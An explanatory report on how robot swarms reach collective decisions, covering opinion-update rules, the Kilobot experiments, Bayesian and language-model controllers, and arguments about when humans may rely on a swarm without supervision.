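# Robot swarm decisions: how far they can be trusted and when humans can rely on them without oversight

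## What a swarm decision is and what relying on it means

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinates through local sensing and communication. It has no central controller, so the robots have to make decisions as a group, and the people who deploy them have to judge how far to rely on those decisions. Researchers hope to use swarms for search and rescue, ocean cleaning and space exploration, where the area to cover is large and some robots will probably be lost.

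Suppose an earthquake has brought down two apartment blocks on the same street. Fifty small robots arrive with enough battery to search only one block properly. Each robot samples sound and heat near the rubble and exchanges readings with nearby robots, and after a few minutes nearly all of them are heading for the eastern block. Their operator can let them go in, or she can hold them at the entrance while she flies a camera over both sites and asks the neighbours who was at home. The check might catch a mistake, but it takes twenty minutes, and a person under the eastern block may not survive that long.

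### Swarms, fleets and piloted drones

*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) describes swarm robots as interacting only locally, without global information or a leader. Designers accept these limits to get a system that works at different sizes, in different environments and for different goals, and that keeps working when individual robots fail. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) attributes this robustness to the robots' similarity, the absence of a single point of failure and the group's ability to reorganise when the situation changes.

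These are design aims, and a given swarm may not meet them. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a perspective article from the IRIDIA laboratory in Brussels, criticizes researchers for often assuming that swarms are fault-tolerant, flexible and scalable without checking. The team knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm as of June 2025. Most evidence about swarm decisions therefore comes from simulations and small laboratory robots.

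A centrally scheduled fleet can look much like a swarm from outside. In a warehouse, one server may track the position of every cart and send each one to its next shelf. If the carts do something odd, an engineer can open the schedule and look for the faulty instruction. If the server fails, the carts stop. A swarm has no schedule to open, because its plan exists only in the states of fifty machines, none of which holds all of it. The distinction is not sharp, and the IRIDIA article argues that engineers should combine the two approaches more often, since a swarm can use centralised components where they help and still remain distributed. Fifty robots that report their readings to an operator's tablet are still a swarm, provided that the tablet does not make the decision.

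Large numbers do not make a swarm either. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck several airbases deep inside Russia in Operation Spider's Web. *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (Chatham House, 2025) relays Ukrainian figures of 117 drones used and 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed. President Zelensky said that the operation involved "a corresponding number of drone operators". On that account there was roughly one pilot per drone and a human behind each strike, so the attack is not evidence of how well robots make decisions together.

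### A choice that belongs to no single robot

Valentini and colleagues define collective decision-making as a process in which a group makes a choice that nobody can afterwards attribute to any one member. In the street, one robot may have detected tapping from the eastern block, and another may have turned east because most of its neighbours had. If either robot had been missing, the swarm would probably have gone the same way. An investigator could read all fifty logs without finding the decision in any of them, which makes it hard to say who should answer for a bad decision.

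For a choice among a fixed number of options, which they call the best-of-n problem, Valentini and colleagues also give a test of when the swarm has decided. Let N be the number of robots and M the number that favour the same option. The swarm has made a collective decision when

M ≥ (1 − δ)N,

where the designer sets δ at zero or at some value far below 0.5. With fifty robots and δ = 0.1, forty-five of them must favour the eastern block. With δ = 0 all fifty must, and the authors call that a consensus decision. Designers do not always want unanimity. Where conditions change over time, a few robots that have not joined the majority keep exploring and may find something better, so five stragglers on the operator's screen need not mean that anything is amiss.

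The inequality does not depend on where the survivors are, so forty-five robots heading to an empty building satisfy it just as well as forty-five heading to the right one. Robots that copy their neighbours have not checked the location separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the location is right. People watching a swarm converge can easily forget this, because agreement among people who have looked into a matter separately is usually good evidence.

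Agreeing on one option also differs from dividing up work. Honeybees choosing a nest site must all settle on the same one, whereas ants divide themselves among foraging, brood care and nest building, and switch jobs as the colony's needs change. Roboticists call the bees' problem consensus achievement and the ants' problem task allocation. If thirty robots had gone east and twenty west, the swarm would have allocated tasks, and a poor split would have slowed the search in one block. When all fifty agree on one block, a mistake leaves the other unsearched. The case for a human check is therefore clearest when a swarm commits to a single option.

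### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is a property of the swarm. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, defines a robot's reliability as the probability that it will successfully complete its assigned tasks. For a swarm, a usable definition is the probability that it decides correctly, or works without failure, under stated conditions for a stated time. If a swarm picked the right building in 95 of 100 trials on dry concrete in daylight, the operator would still know little about how it would perform on wet rubble at night. Deciding correctly and working without failure are also different, since all fifty robots may run perfectly and choose the empty block, or ten may break down and the other forty choose well.

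The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Later work on robots and swarms still uses this definition. Reliance is an action, so the operator relies on the swarm when she lets it enter the eastern block, whether or not she trusts it.

Lee and See had good reason to separate trust from reliance. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk or as the state of being at risk. But what people do with a machine also depends on their workload, their grasp of the situation and their confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it. The operator in the street may doubt the swarm and still let it go in because she has three other streets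 to deal with. Measuring her trust by counting her interventions would overstate it.

Philosophers often use "trust" in a narrower sense. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their good will towards you, while merely relying on them may mean depending on their habits, fears or interest in profit. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. In this sense nobody can trust a swarm, because it has neither good will nor ill will towards its operator. The operator could still be betrayed by a manufacturer who made the test results look better than they were, because she would have been depending on people.

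Good will may be the wrong criterion for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections, which are that people seem to trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers ignore motive and say that we trust whenever we judge the risk of relying to be low. The operator could then trust her swarm, but trusting would no longer differ from relying. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* treats trust as an attitude distinct from reliance, and one we can also take toward objects. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, has stopped asking whether it will hold. Donatella Donati (2025) holds that dealings with autonomous agents are morally more complex than reliance on an inanimate object but fall short of genuine trust.

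The outcome of this dispute matters little for deciding when humans may leave a swarm alone. That question is about reliance, specifically when people are justified in acting on the swarm's choice without checking it. The justification has to rest on how reliable the swarm is and how much harm an error would do, and neither depends on whether the operator's state of mind counts as trust. Trust in Lee and See's sense still matters because it influences whether operators intervene, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on.

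### Overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust"; more recent authors, including Kalluri, call the latter "undertrust". Overtrust leads to misuse, or unwarranted reliance on the system. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of having them at risk.

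People can trust a robot too much even when the evidence against it is in plain view. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of how people and swarms share control, cites an emergency evacuation experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route.

A single level of trust is too crude for most systems, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If a swarm's accuracy halves and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. Our operator might have good reason to trust her robots to map a stairwell but little reason to trust them to tell a human voice from a dripping pipe.

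People need to see how well a system performs to calibrate their trust in it, and this is hard with a swarm. In the user studies behind *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, participants supervised swarms that foraged for targets. They tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly see how well it was doing the task. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports a similar result from an online experiment. Participants' trust fell as more robots in the swarm degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm acquired.

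That result looks like undertrust, but I would treat it with caution, partly because the experimenters measured trust as an intention to rely, which Lee and See would place one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. The participants' reaction also has a reasonable basis, because a swarm that has lost a third of its robots and still finds its targets has fewer robots to spare. Someone who expects more losses should lower her estimate of its future reliability.

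Kalluri's simulation shows how far trust could in principle diverge from performance. Of the scenarios he ran, the one with an unreliable robot had the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest task success rate (33.4%). The scenario with the lowest trust score (38.2) had the highest productivity. The simulated people were software agents in teams of two to ten, and the model's effects fell within published ranges for only four of the eight factors he checked. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how real operators behave, but they do give a reason to measure the gap between trust and capability directly, since a high trust score could accompany either a good system or a bad one.

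### Approval, veto and no oversight

The operator's options in the street depend on which of three arrangements somebody chose beforehand. Under approval, a human must confirm each decision before the swarm acts. If the operator is busy or the radio link drops, the robots wait at the entrance. Under a veto, the swarm goes ahead unless the human stops it, so if the link drops, the robots go in. Under no oversight, no human watches or can intervene during the mission, perhaps because the robots are too deep in the rubble for radio or because they make decisions too fast for anyone to follow.

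Engineers often call an arrangement close to the veto "human-on-the-loop". *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a supervisor who delegates a task to an autonomous system and balances watching it against other work. In the study, 51 participants supervised a simulated ring of robots that searched for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres on a side. The ring followed its own course, and the supervisor chose its radius, from 1 to 10 kilometres. A wider ring moved faster but was worse at detecting survivors. Participants also had a secondary task that counted towards their score, so watching the robots took attention from other work, as it would for anyone in charge of several sites. These supervisors could do more than stop the machine, but, as with a veto, the search went on whether or not they acted.

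A veto provides oversight only if the operator has time to understand the swarm's decision and stop it. If the robots enter a building three seconds after choosing it, and the operator needs thirty seconds to understand the screen, then even if the manual calls this oversight, the operator has none over that decision.

Oversight is also separate from who steers. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (2018) compares a manual mode, in which the operator picks headings for a flocking swarm, with an autonomous mode, in which a search algorithm picks them, and a mixed mode that switches control between human and swarm when performance declines. Even in the autonomous mode, a person may still be watching the swarm, ready to stop it. An operator may think her swarm excellent and keep a veto because regulations require one, so the veto doesn't show that she distrusts the swarm.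 Between people, by contrast, heavy monitoring eventually crowds out trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

"No oversight" means that no human supervises the swarm during the mission. Before the mission, engineers can test the swarm for months, and an authority can restrict it to certain buildings, hours and weather. Afterwards, investigators can read the logs, compare the swarm's choice with what rescuers found in both blocks, and withdraw permission for the next deployment. None of these measures allows anyone to turn the robots around once they have entered the wrong building. Someone who proposes to send a swarm out unsupervised is therefore assuming that the preparation was good enough, and that the damage from one wrong choice is bearable until the review.

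## How robot swarms reach a decision

To prepare a swarm for a mission without oversight, engineers need to know how fifty robots come to favour one building and what could lead them to choose the wrong one. In most methods, each robot holds a provisional preference, which roboticists call its opinion. It broadcasts this opinion to nearby robots and updates it by a fixed rule when it receives theirs. The designers' choice of rule determines how much accuracy the swarm gives up for speed.

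### Option quality and option cost

In the best-of-n problem, a swarm has decided once it reaches the (1 − δ)N threshold, whether or not it has chosen the best option. To define "best", *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* gives each option i two numbers. Its quality, ρᵢ, measures how good the option is for the swarm's purpose, and is greater than 0 and at most 1. Its cost, σᵢ, is the average time a robot needs to sample that quality once. In the earthquake street, quality might be the strength of the tapping and body heat near a block, and cost might be the minutes a robot spends driving there and listening.

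Robots have to measure an option's quality, but the time it takes to visit the option affects the decision even if no robot measures it. Some ants find the shorter of two paths to food although no ant compares the lengths. Ants on the shorter path complete more trips, so they lay scent on it more often, and the scent draws in other ants. A nearby apartment block would gain an advantage in the same way, because robots would return from it sooner and report on it more often. The risk that a block will collapse has no such effect unless it slows the robots down, so a designer who wants the swarm to avoid dangerous buildings has to include danger in the quality score.

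If all the options are equal in quality and in the time they take to reach, any of them will do and the swarm only has to break the tie. If they differ only in travel time, the quickest to reach is best, and if they differ only in quality, the one with the highest quality is best. When they differ in both, one option may be best on both counts, as when the block with more signs of life is also nearer. The swarm's bias towards quick trips then helps it. Quality and travel time may also favour different options, as when the survivors are in the far block. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, says that this case has no unique best option and that the designer has to settle the trade-off. An operator who sees her swarm choose the nearer block therefore can't judge the choice without knowing how much delay the designer thought a better option was worth.

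The formalism also assumes that the question and its possible answers are already given. Khaluf, Simoens and Hamann (2019), in *The Neglected Pieces of Designing Collective Decision-Making Processes*, criticise swarm research because most studies assume that every robot already knows a decision is due and knows the options, or at least how to find them. In the street, a person supplied both the question and the options when she sent the robots to choose between two blocks. If the survivors are in a buried bus, the swarm can miss them however well it chooses between the blocks.

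### One cycle, borrowed from honeybees

When honeybees look for a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and advertise them with a waggle dance, which lasts longer for better sites. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, turned this behaviour into a program for robots. A robot leaves a shared meeting area, the "nest", travels to the site it currently favours and explores it to estimate its quality. It then returns to the nest and broadcasts its opinion at short range for a random period, whose average is the site's quality multiplied by a time the designer sets. If that time is eight minutes, a robot back from a site of quality 0.5 advertises for four minutes on average. Before it leaves again, it applies an update rule to its neighbours' opinions to choose which site to visit next.

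In this cycle, a site's quality affects the outcome only through how long each robot advertises it, since neighbours are more likely to encounter an opinion that is advertised for longer. Robots never compare two sites or tell their neighbours how good their own site is. A robot that overrates a site advertises it for too long once, then makes a fresh estimate on its next visit. Valentini and colleagues tested this in simulation with two sites whose qualities differed by only about 0.03. They added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to each measurement, and the probability of choosing the better site hardly changed. However, those errors were independent from robot to robot, and a sensor flaw shared by the whole swarm would not average out.

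The robots also have to mix for the cycle to work. If those that favour the eastern block gather on the eastern side of the nest, they will mostly hear each other, and the swarm may split into camps and stop making progress. Designers have the robots wander while they advertise to prevent this. Randomly drawn advertising times also help by keeping the robots from moving in step.

### Three rules for changing an opinion

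Suppose thirty of the fifty robots favour the eastern block and twenty the western one, and messages in the nest occur in the same proportion. To isolate the effect of the rule, assume for now that both blocks are equally good, so all robots advertise for the same length of time.

Under the voter rule, each robot copies one neighbour at random. Each western robot has a 60% chance of copying an eastern one, so on average twelve of the twenty switch. Twelve of the thirty eastern robots also switch on average, because each has a 40% chance of copying a western one, so the expected split remains thirty to twenty.

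Under the majority rule, a robot counts its own opinion along with its neighbours' and adopts the most common one. If 30 of 50 robots favour the east and each consults two random neighbours, a robot that favours the west switches only when both neighbours favour the east, which has a probability of 0.6² = 0.36. A robot that favours the east switches with a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. On average, 7.2 robots switch to the east and 4.8 switch to the west, so the eastern majority grows.

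Cross-inhibition adds an undecided state. A robot that receives a conflicting message drops its opinion without adopting the new one. While undecided, it broadcasts nothing, and it adopts the next opinion it receives. A robot that favors west therefore needs two messages in a row for east before it switches to east. The table shows the average result after each robot has updated once or, for cross-inhibition, after each has read two messages from an unchanged mix of opinions.

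| Rule | West to east | East to west | Now favour east | Now favour west | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 12 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Majority, two neighbours | 7.2 | 4.8 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Majority, eight neighbours | 11.9 | 5.2 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Cross-inhibition | 7.2 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 12.8 | 12 |

The majority rule and cross-inhibition both widen an existing lead, and the majority rule widens it more when each robot polls more neighbours. Neither rule depends on how the lead arose, so if chance had put thirty robots on the western side, the same rules would have led the swarm west.

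### Why the majority rule is faster and less accurate

Now let site A be better than site B, and let a and b be the numbers of robots advertising each. Robots advertise A for longer, so they also reconsider it less often. For a large and well-mixed swarm, the equations in the 2014 paper and in Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, reduce to two simple ratios between the robots that move from B to A and those that move from A to B:

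Voter rule: ρA / ρB

Majority rule with two neighbours: (ρA / ρB) × (a / b)

The voter ratio is above 1 whenever A is better, however few robots favour A. The swarm therefore drifts towards the better site from any starting point, and an infinitely large swarm is certain to reach it. In a real swarm, chance can overcome the drift. Valentini and colleagues modelled ten robots choosing between two sites, one 87.5% as good as the other. The probability of a correct consensus was close to the share of robots that favoured the better site at the start. That probability rose quickly with swarm size, because random swings matter less when there are more robots.

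Under the majority rule, the ratio of A's advertisers to B's (a/b) multiplies A's quality advantage (ρA/ρB). If A has more advertisers, the swarm converges sooner. If B's lead is large enough to bring the product below 1, the swarm moves to B, the worse site. The tipping point is where b/a equals ρA/ρB. When A is twice as good as B, B's advertisers must outnumber A's by more than two to one for the swarm to choose B. When B is 90% as good as A, a split of 53 to 47 in favour of B is enough.

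The same ratios explain why the gain in speed varies so much. When two sites are almost equally good, the voter rule's flows in each direction nearly cancel, so the swarm takes a very long time to settle. By the 2015 paper's calculations, the majority rule is up to a thousand times as fast in extreme cases, but only 1.61 times as fast in the setting the researchers built with robots. Polling more neighbours speeds up the decision further but makes it less accurate, because a smaller early lead is then enough for the swarm to settle on the worse site. Groups with an even number of members are slower and less accurate than odd ones, since a robot that faces a tie keeps its opinion, which helps whichever side is already ahead.

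The best rule therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with a delay. A swarm searching for trapped people might reasonably use the majority rule if the robots can quickly move on to the other block. If the decision is irreversible, the slower rule looks better, provided the batteries last.

### The experiment with 100 Kilobots

Valentini and colleagues tested the majority rule on 100 Kilobots, robots 3.3 centimetres across that cost about €110 each and move on vibrating legs at about a centimetre per second. The arena measured 100 by 190 centimetres, with the nest in the middle and a site at each end. Site A was twice as good as site B, and half the robots initially favoured each. The researchers set g at 8.4 minutes, and a round trip to a site took about six minutes on average.

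Each robot collected opinions for three seconds before it left the nest. It could use the opinions of up to 24 neighbours in one setting and up to four in the other. The average group polled, including the robot itself, was 8.57 robots in the first setting and 4.4 in the second. Each setting had ten runs of 90 minutes.

The swarm passed a 90% majority for the better site after about 60 minutes with large neighbourhoods and about 70 minutes with small ones. *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) later gave 95% confidence intervals of 55 to 69 minutes and 66 to 80 minutes for these times. The difference in growth rate between the two settings was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so the ten-minute gap is approximate. All twenty runs ended with a large majority for the better site.

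The swarm almost never reached full consensus. The 2016 paper suggests robot failure as the likely cause. On average, 0.7 robots per run had a flat battery, a stuck motor or a short circuit after a collision. Others had such poorly calibrated motors that they could not reach the sites or get back to the nest, so they had no chance to change their opinion. With δ = 0.1 the swarm made the right decision every time, but with δ = 0, which requires unanimity, it would hardly ever have made a decision, because a single broken robot can block one.

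The experiment shows that opinions can spread correctly through a large group of crude robots. It provides much less evidence about whether the robots can judge a site themselves, because five upside-down Kilobots at the edge of each site broadcast its quality to any robot that came near. The task was also fairly easy, because the swarm started evenly split and one site was twice as good as the other. Twenty correct runs are not many, since a swarm that chose wrongly one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of completing them without a mistake.

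The researchers used equations to support the claim that the majority rule is less accurate than the voter rule, because robot runs were too expensive to repeat often enough for a meaningful statistical test. Their model predicted the final outcome correctly but reached it about three times faster than the real robots did. They suspect that the robots got in each other's way and so mixed less well than the model assumed. They also expect the correction to differ in other settings, so an engineer can't assume that the factor of three holds for a swarm in rubble.

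The Kilobots took an hour to choose between two sites, which the researchers attribute to the robots' limited speed, since each made only about seven trips in 90 minutes. Faster robots would probably save time in the nest as well as on the trips, because they would mix more quickly.

### Cross-inhibition and swarms that stall

The voter rule's guarantee holds only if robots update on what their neighbours broadcast. In *Bio-inspired decision making in swarms under biases from stubborn robots, corrupted communication*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) simulated Kilobots that sometimes broke this condition. The robots had to work out whether red or blue tiles covered more of the floor, but occasionally one ignored its neighbours and updated its opinion from the colour of the tile beneath it. Designers may want this behaviour because it lets a swarm detect changes in its surroundings.

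When robots never ignored their neighbours, the voter rule was more accurate than cross-inhibition at telling similar options apart. Cross-inhibition occasionally settled on the worse option, for much the same reason as the majority rule does, which is that a large enough lead tends to grow. When robots sometimes updated their opinions independently of their neighbours, cross-inhibition was more accurate. When the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, the voter rule held a stable majority only if independent updates made up no more than about 5% of the total. With a larger share, the swarm stayed near an even split.

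Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority with up to about 40% independent updates, as long as a robot that saw a conflicting tile became undecided. If the robot switched directly to the other colour instead, the limit was about 17%. A moderate number of independent updates even made cross-inhibition more accurate, because the swarm could no longer stay stuck on the worse option. The same equations describe stubborn robots and falsified messages, so these results are also relevant to swarms with hostile robots.

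Cross-inhibition was also faster, and its speed barely changed with swarm size, whereas the voter rule slowed down as the swarm grew. The simulations left out collisions and crowding, which tend to get worse in large swarms, so I expect real robots to scale less well.

### How a robot could tell that the swarm has decided

Under all three rules, a robot has only its own opinion, its latest estimate of one site and the messages it has just received from nearby robots. It has no count of opinions across the swarm. In the Kilobot experiment, the researchers worked out when the majority had passed 90%, while the robots went on exploring and advertising as before.

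A robot cannot reliably judge how much of the swarm agrees by polling a few neighbours. If 90% of a well-mixed swarm favours the east, four polled neighbours will all favour it 66% of the time. If only 70% favours the east, all four will still do so 24% of the time. A robot that treated unanimous neighbours as proof that the swarm had decided would often start digging too early, and the error would be worse if like-minded robots had gathered in one place.

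Ants and bees have a better method, called quorum sensing. An individual tracks how often it meets others who support the same site, and it commits once that support passes a threshold. In a doctoral thesis, Parker built quorum testing into a decision process for robots that uses only local, anonymous communication, and reports good decisions in simulation and with real robots despite noisy sensors. Parker and Zhang's published experiments used up to 15 robots. The 2014 program, which its designers call the weighted voter model, is in effect a simplified version of Parker's process without the quorum test. Removing the test made the mathematics easier, but it also took away the step a robot would use to determine when to act.

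A high quorum makes a premature decision less likely, but it also makes the decision take longer. A quorum measures support at only one moment. Zakir and colleagues counted a run as accurate if at least 75% of the robots favoured the better option at some point before the time limit. Some swarms using the voter rule met this standard only briefly, while fluctuating around a nearly even split. A sensible test would also require the majority to last for some time.

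Whether and how the robots test for a quorum matters for approval and veto, because both need a moment when there is a decision to confirm or stop. If the robots have no quorum test, the operator's tablet has to collect and count their opinions. If their test works differently from the tablet's count, the first robots may enter the building while the screen still shows an open choice.

Commitment to one option is a drawback when the best option can change. In another doctoral thesis, Talamali gave robots rules for discarding outdated information, so that a swarm could leave a site that had disappeared or move to a better one that had just appeared. Local communication made this easier. A swarm that can change its choice is safer in a shifting environment, but its operator can never be quite sure that the robots will carry out the choice she approved.

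### Sharing estimates as well as votes

Unlike voting, Bayesian methods record how much evidence supports a robot's opinion. Each robot starts with a rough belief about the options, updates it by the rules of probability as observations come in, and tracks how uncertain it still is.

Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated fifty robots that had to find the safer of two areas, where hazardous events occurred at random and at unknown rates. For each area, a robot stores the number of events a and the total waiting time b. After n more events with waiting times x₁ to xₙ, it adds n to a and x₁ + … + xₙ to b. It estimates the usual wait as b/(a + 1), so nine events and a total wait of 200,000 time steps give an estimate of 20,000.

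Back in the nest, the robot averages its values of a and b with those it receives from others. It also computes a 95% confidence interval for the wait in each area. Once the two intervals are well separated, it favours the area with the longer wait, but it becomes undecided again if they are no longer separated. A majority vote among neighbours still determines which area it visits next, but the robot ignores the vote until it has eight observations from each side. The researchers added this delay to address the tipping-point problem, since a few early outliers could otherwise bias the whole swarm.

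In the easier version of the task, events were twice as frequent in the dangerous area as in the safe one. In the harder version, they were a third more frequent. The researchers report that the swarm consistently chose the correct area, and did so faster and with less exposure to hazards than with simpler methods. However, the simulated events never damaged a robot. In a real hazard, the robots that learned most about the dangerous area might not come back to report it.

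Each robot in this swarm has a measure of its own certainty, which a voting robot lacks, but it can't tell whether the others agree. The simulation software ended each run when all fifty robots had chosen the same area or, in a variant, when every robot had chosen one area or the other. Sharing beliefs also makes the robots' estimates depend on one another, so fifty narrow confidence intervals are weaker evidence than they would be if the robots had made their estimates independently.

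A swarm's decision also depends on what the robots share. In *Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Robots for Surface Inspection* (2024), robots judge whether more than half of a surface has some property, such as vibration. In one version, they always broadcast their latest raw observation. In another, once a robot makes its final decision, it keeps broadcasting that instead. Both messages are a single yes or no, so a robot receiving them can count another robot's decision repeatedly, as if each broadcast were new evidence.

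*Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) summarises earlier experiments, which found that robots decided faster when they broadcast their verdicts and more accurately when they waited longer between observations. Earlier work also showed that samples from neighbouring spots, which tend to resemble each other, hurt accuracy. Bayesian swarms therefore face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as voting swarms.

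### Evolved, learned and language-model controllers

Engineers can also let a computer search for the robots' behaviour. A genetic algorithm tries out many controllers in simulation, keeps the most successful and varies them over many generations. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error to earn more reward. These methods can find behaviour that no designer would have thought of. But Valentini's 2019 review recommends simple, hand-written rules, partly because engineers can model them mathematically. They can calculate the majority rule's tipping point with a line of algebra, but usually have to look for one in a swarm controlled by an evolved neural network by running the swarm many times.

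Tuned controllers also tend to overfit to their training conditions. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, tried to avoid this by giving each robot access to a large language model. The robots searched an arena for objects and carried them to a central zone. A conventional program handled movement and sensing, and consulted the model after a delivery, a return with nothing, or a minute of fruitless search. The model then picked from a short list of actions, such as returning to the site of the last find or searching somewhere new. If it answered too late or chose an action not on the list, the conventional program took over.

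In simulations with four to ten robots, the language-model version collected more objects than a version tuned by genetic algorithm in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena size and object layout. The researchers had tuned the second version for only one of those combinations, so the result supports the claim that a language model copes better with unfamiliar conditions. The second version might have done better if they had retuned it for each combination.

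Each robot's language model received that robot's recent history and a summary of where other robots had reported finds. The models did not exchange messages, and a server in the central zone supplied the list of finds. Foraging does not require the robots to agree, so they had no group decision to detect. The models gave a written reason with every answer, which the researchers logged, but these reasons had no effect on what the robots did. An investigator reading the logs would find stated reasons for each robot's choices but none for the pattern those choices produced together.

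For tasks that do require agreement, the evidence is thinner. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds that performance falls sharply when a model has to choose every step for more than a handful of robots, partly because models are imprecise with coordinates. In most of the successful systems, a model writes a plan or program once and ordinary software carries it out. Many of these systems rely on a central model, which gives up the local control that defines a swarm. LLM-Flock is an exception. Each drone's model proposes a plan, and the drones then repeatedly revise their plans in light of their neighbours'. This has kept flocks stable in simulation and on physical drones. These drones agree on how to move together, which is easier to check than whether they have picked the right building.

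*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested agreement directly, though with language models rather than robots. Models in a network earned a payoff only if they all settled on the same one of two colours, and they stood to earn different amounts from each colour. Open-source models reached consensus less often than people in comparable experiments, and only when messages went to the whole network. That is a serious limitation for a swarm, whose members communicate locally. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached consensus with messages only to neighbours, and even with no messages.

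All the models, including the strongest, agreed less often when the network consisted of tight clusters. Robots searching rubble will often form such clusters because walls and distance cut their radio links. An engineer who replaces a voting rule with a better language model would still have to test the swarm on the clustered network it will have on site.

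## Three views on when humans may leave a swarm unsupervised

The operator in the earthquake street needs a rule for when to let fifty robots act on a choice she has not checked. Some researchers would let the swarm decide alone (the autonomy view). Others would let a person approve or veto every consequential decision (the supervision view). A third group would rely on the swarm only inside an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, places, times and conditions for which somebody has tested the swarm and permitted it to act (the envelope view).

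Few people defend any of the three views as a complete argument. Most supply one or two premises while writing about something else, and the numbered versions below combine those premises into full arguments.

### The autonomy view: let the swarm decide alone

1. Designers build swarms to coordinate without centralised supervision.
2. By exchanging many noisy judgements, a swarm can choose better than a single robot would.
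3. In the places where swarms would be most useful, communication links fail and events move faster than a person can follow.
4. One person cannot follow a hundred robots closely enough to judge their decision.
5. So people may let the swarm decide without anyone approving or watching the decision.

Zakir and colleagues state the first two premises most directly. They write that swarms are meant to operate autonomously, and that robots which often misread their surroundings can still agree on the best option because they exchange opinions repeatedly. They have in mind cheap, simple robots for places that people cannot easily reach, such as a patient's bloodstream or a fire-damaged building. Their co-author Andreagiovanni Reina drew the practical conclusion earlier, for general readers, in The Next Web's *What robot swarms can teach us about making collective decisions* (2021). He suggests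 that swarms with minimal behaviours could be a viable option where robots must work without human supervision in places people cannot reach.

An unsupervised swarm also has to detect changes in its surroundings without human help. Reina describes an experiment in which 50 Kilobots had to choose the best site while the options changed. The swarm adapted better when each robot could communicate with fewer others. Only a few robots discover a new and better site at first, and if every robot hears every other, the established majority outweighs them. When robots meet occasionally and in small numbers, the minority has a chance to persuade others. The result supports premise 1 because local communication worked better than global communication in this case. Reina limits it to groups whose members follow simple rules and take some time to change one another's opinions.

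Premise 1 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Zakir and colleagues do not use centralised supervision, meaning a controller that coordinates the robots, but a person can still watch such a swarm.

The argument for premise 3 draws mainly on war. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, makes it in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion article published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy. He argues that a person who approves each attack needs a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link in a belt that Ukraine's drone commander estimates is roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Some drones then complete the attack on their own, so the operator's role often ends hundreds of metres before impact.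 Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

Carey allows for exceptions, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and quieter settings, which still leave time for deliberate approval. His evidence also concerns drones that finish an attack individually more than groups that make a choice together. It gives good reason to doubt that approval will always be possible, but little indication of how well a swarm would choose without it.

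Civil missions may have similar communication problems. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, expect these to limit what an operator can see and influence in search and rescue and environmental monitoring. Even a working link can be too slow. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, calls delay a significant problem because it makes the swarm's current state hard for the operator to know.

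Barca's review also reports that one person has supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles. This is not enough to refute premise 4, which is about judging the swarm's decisions. Barca describes the operator's work in such systems as managing the mission at a high level while the vehicles coordinate themselves. A person could do that without being able to tell whether a particular choice the vehicles made was right.

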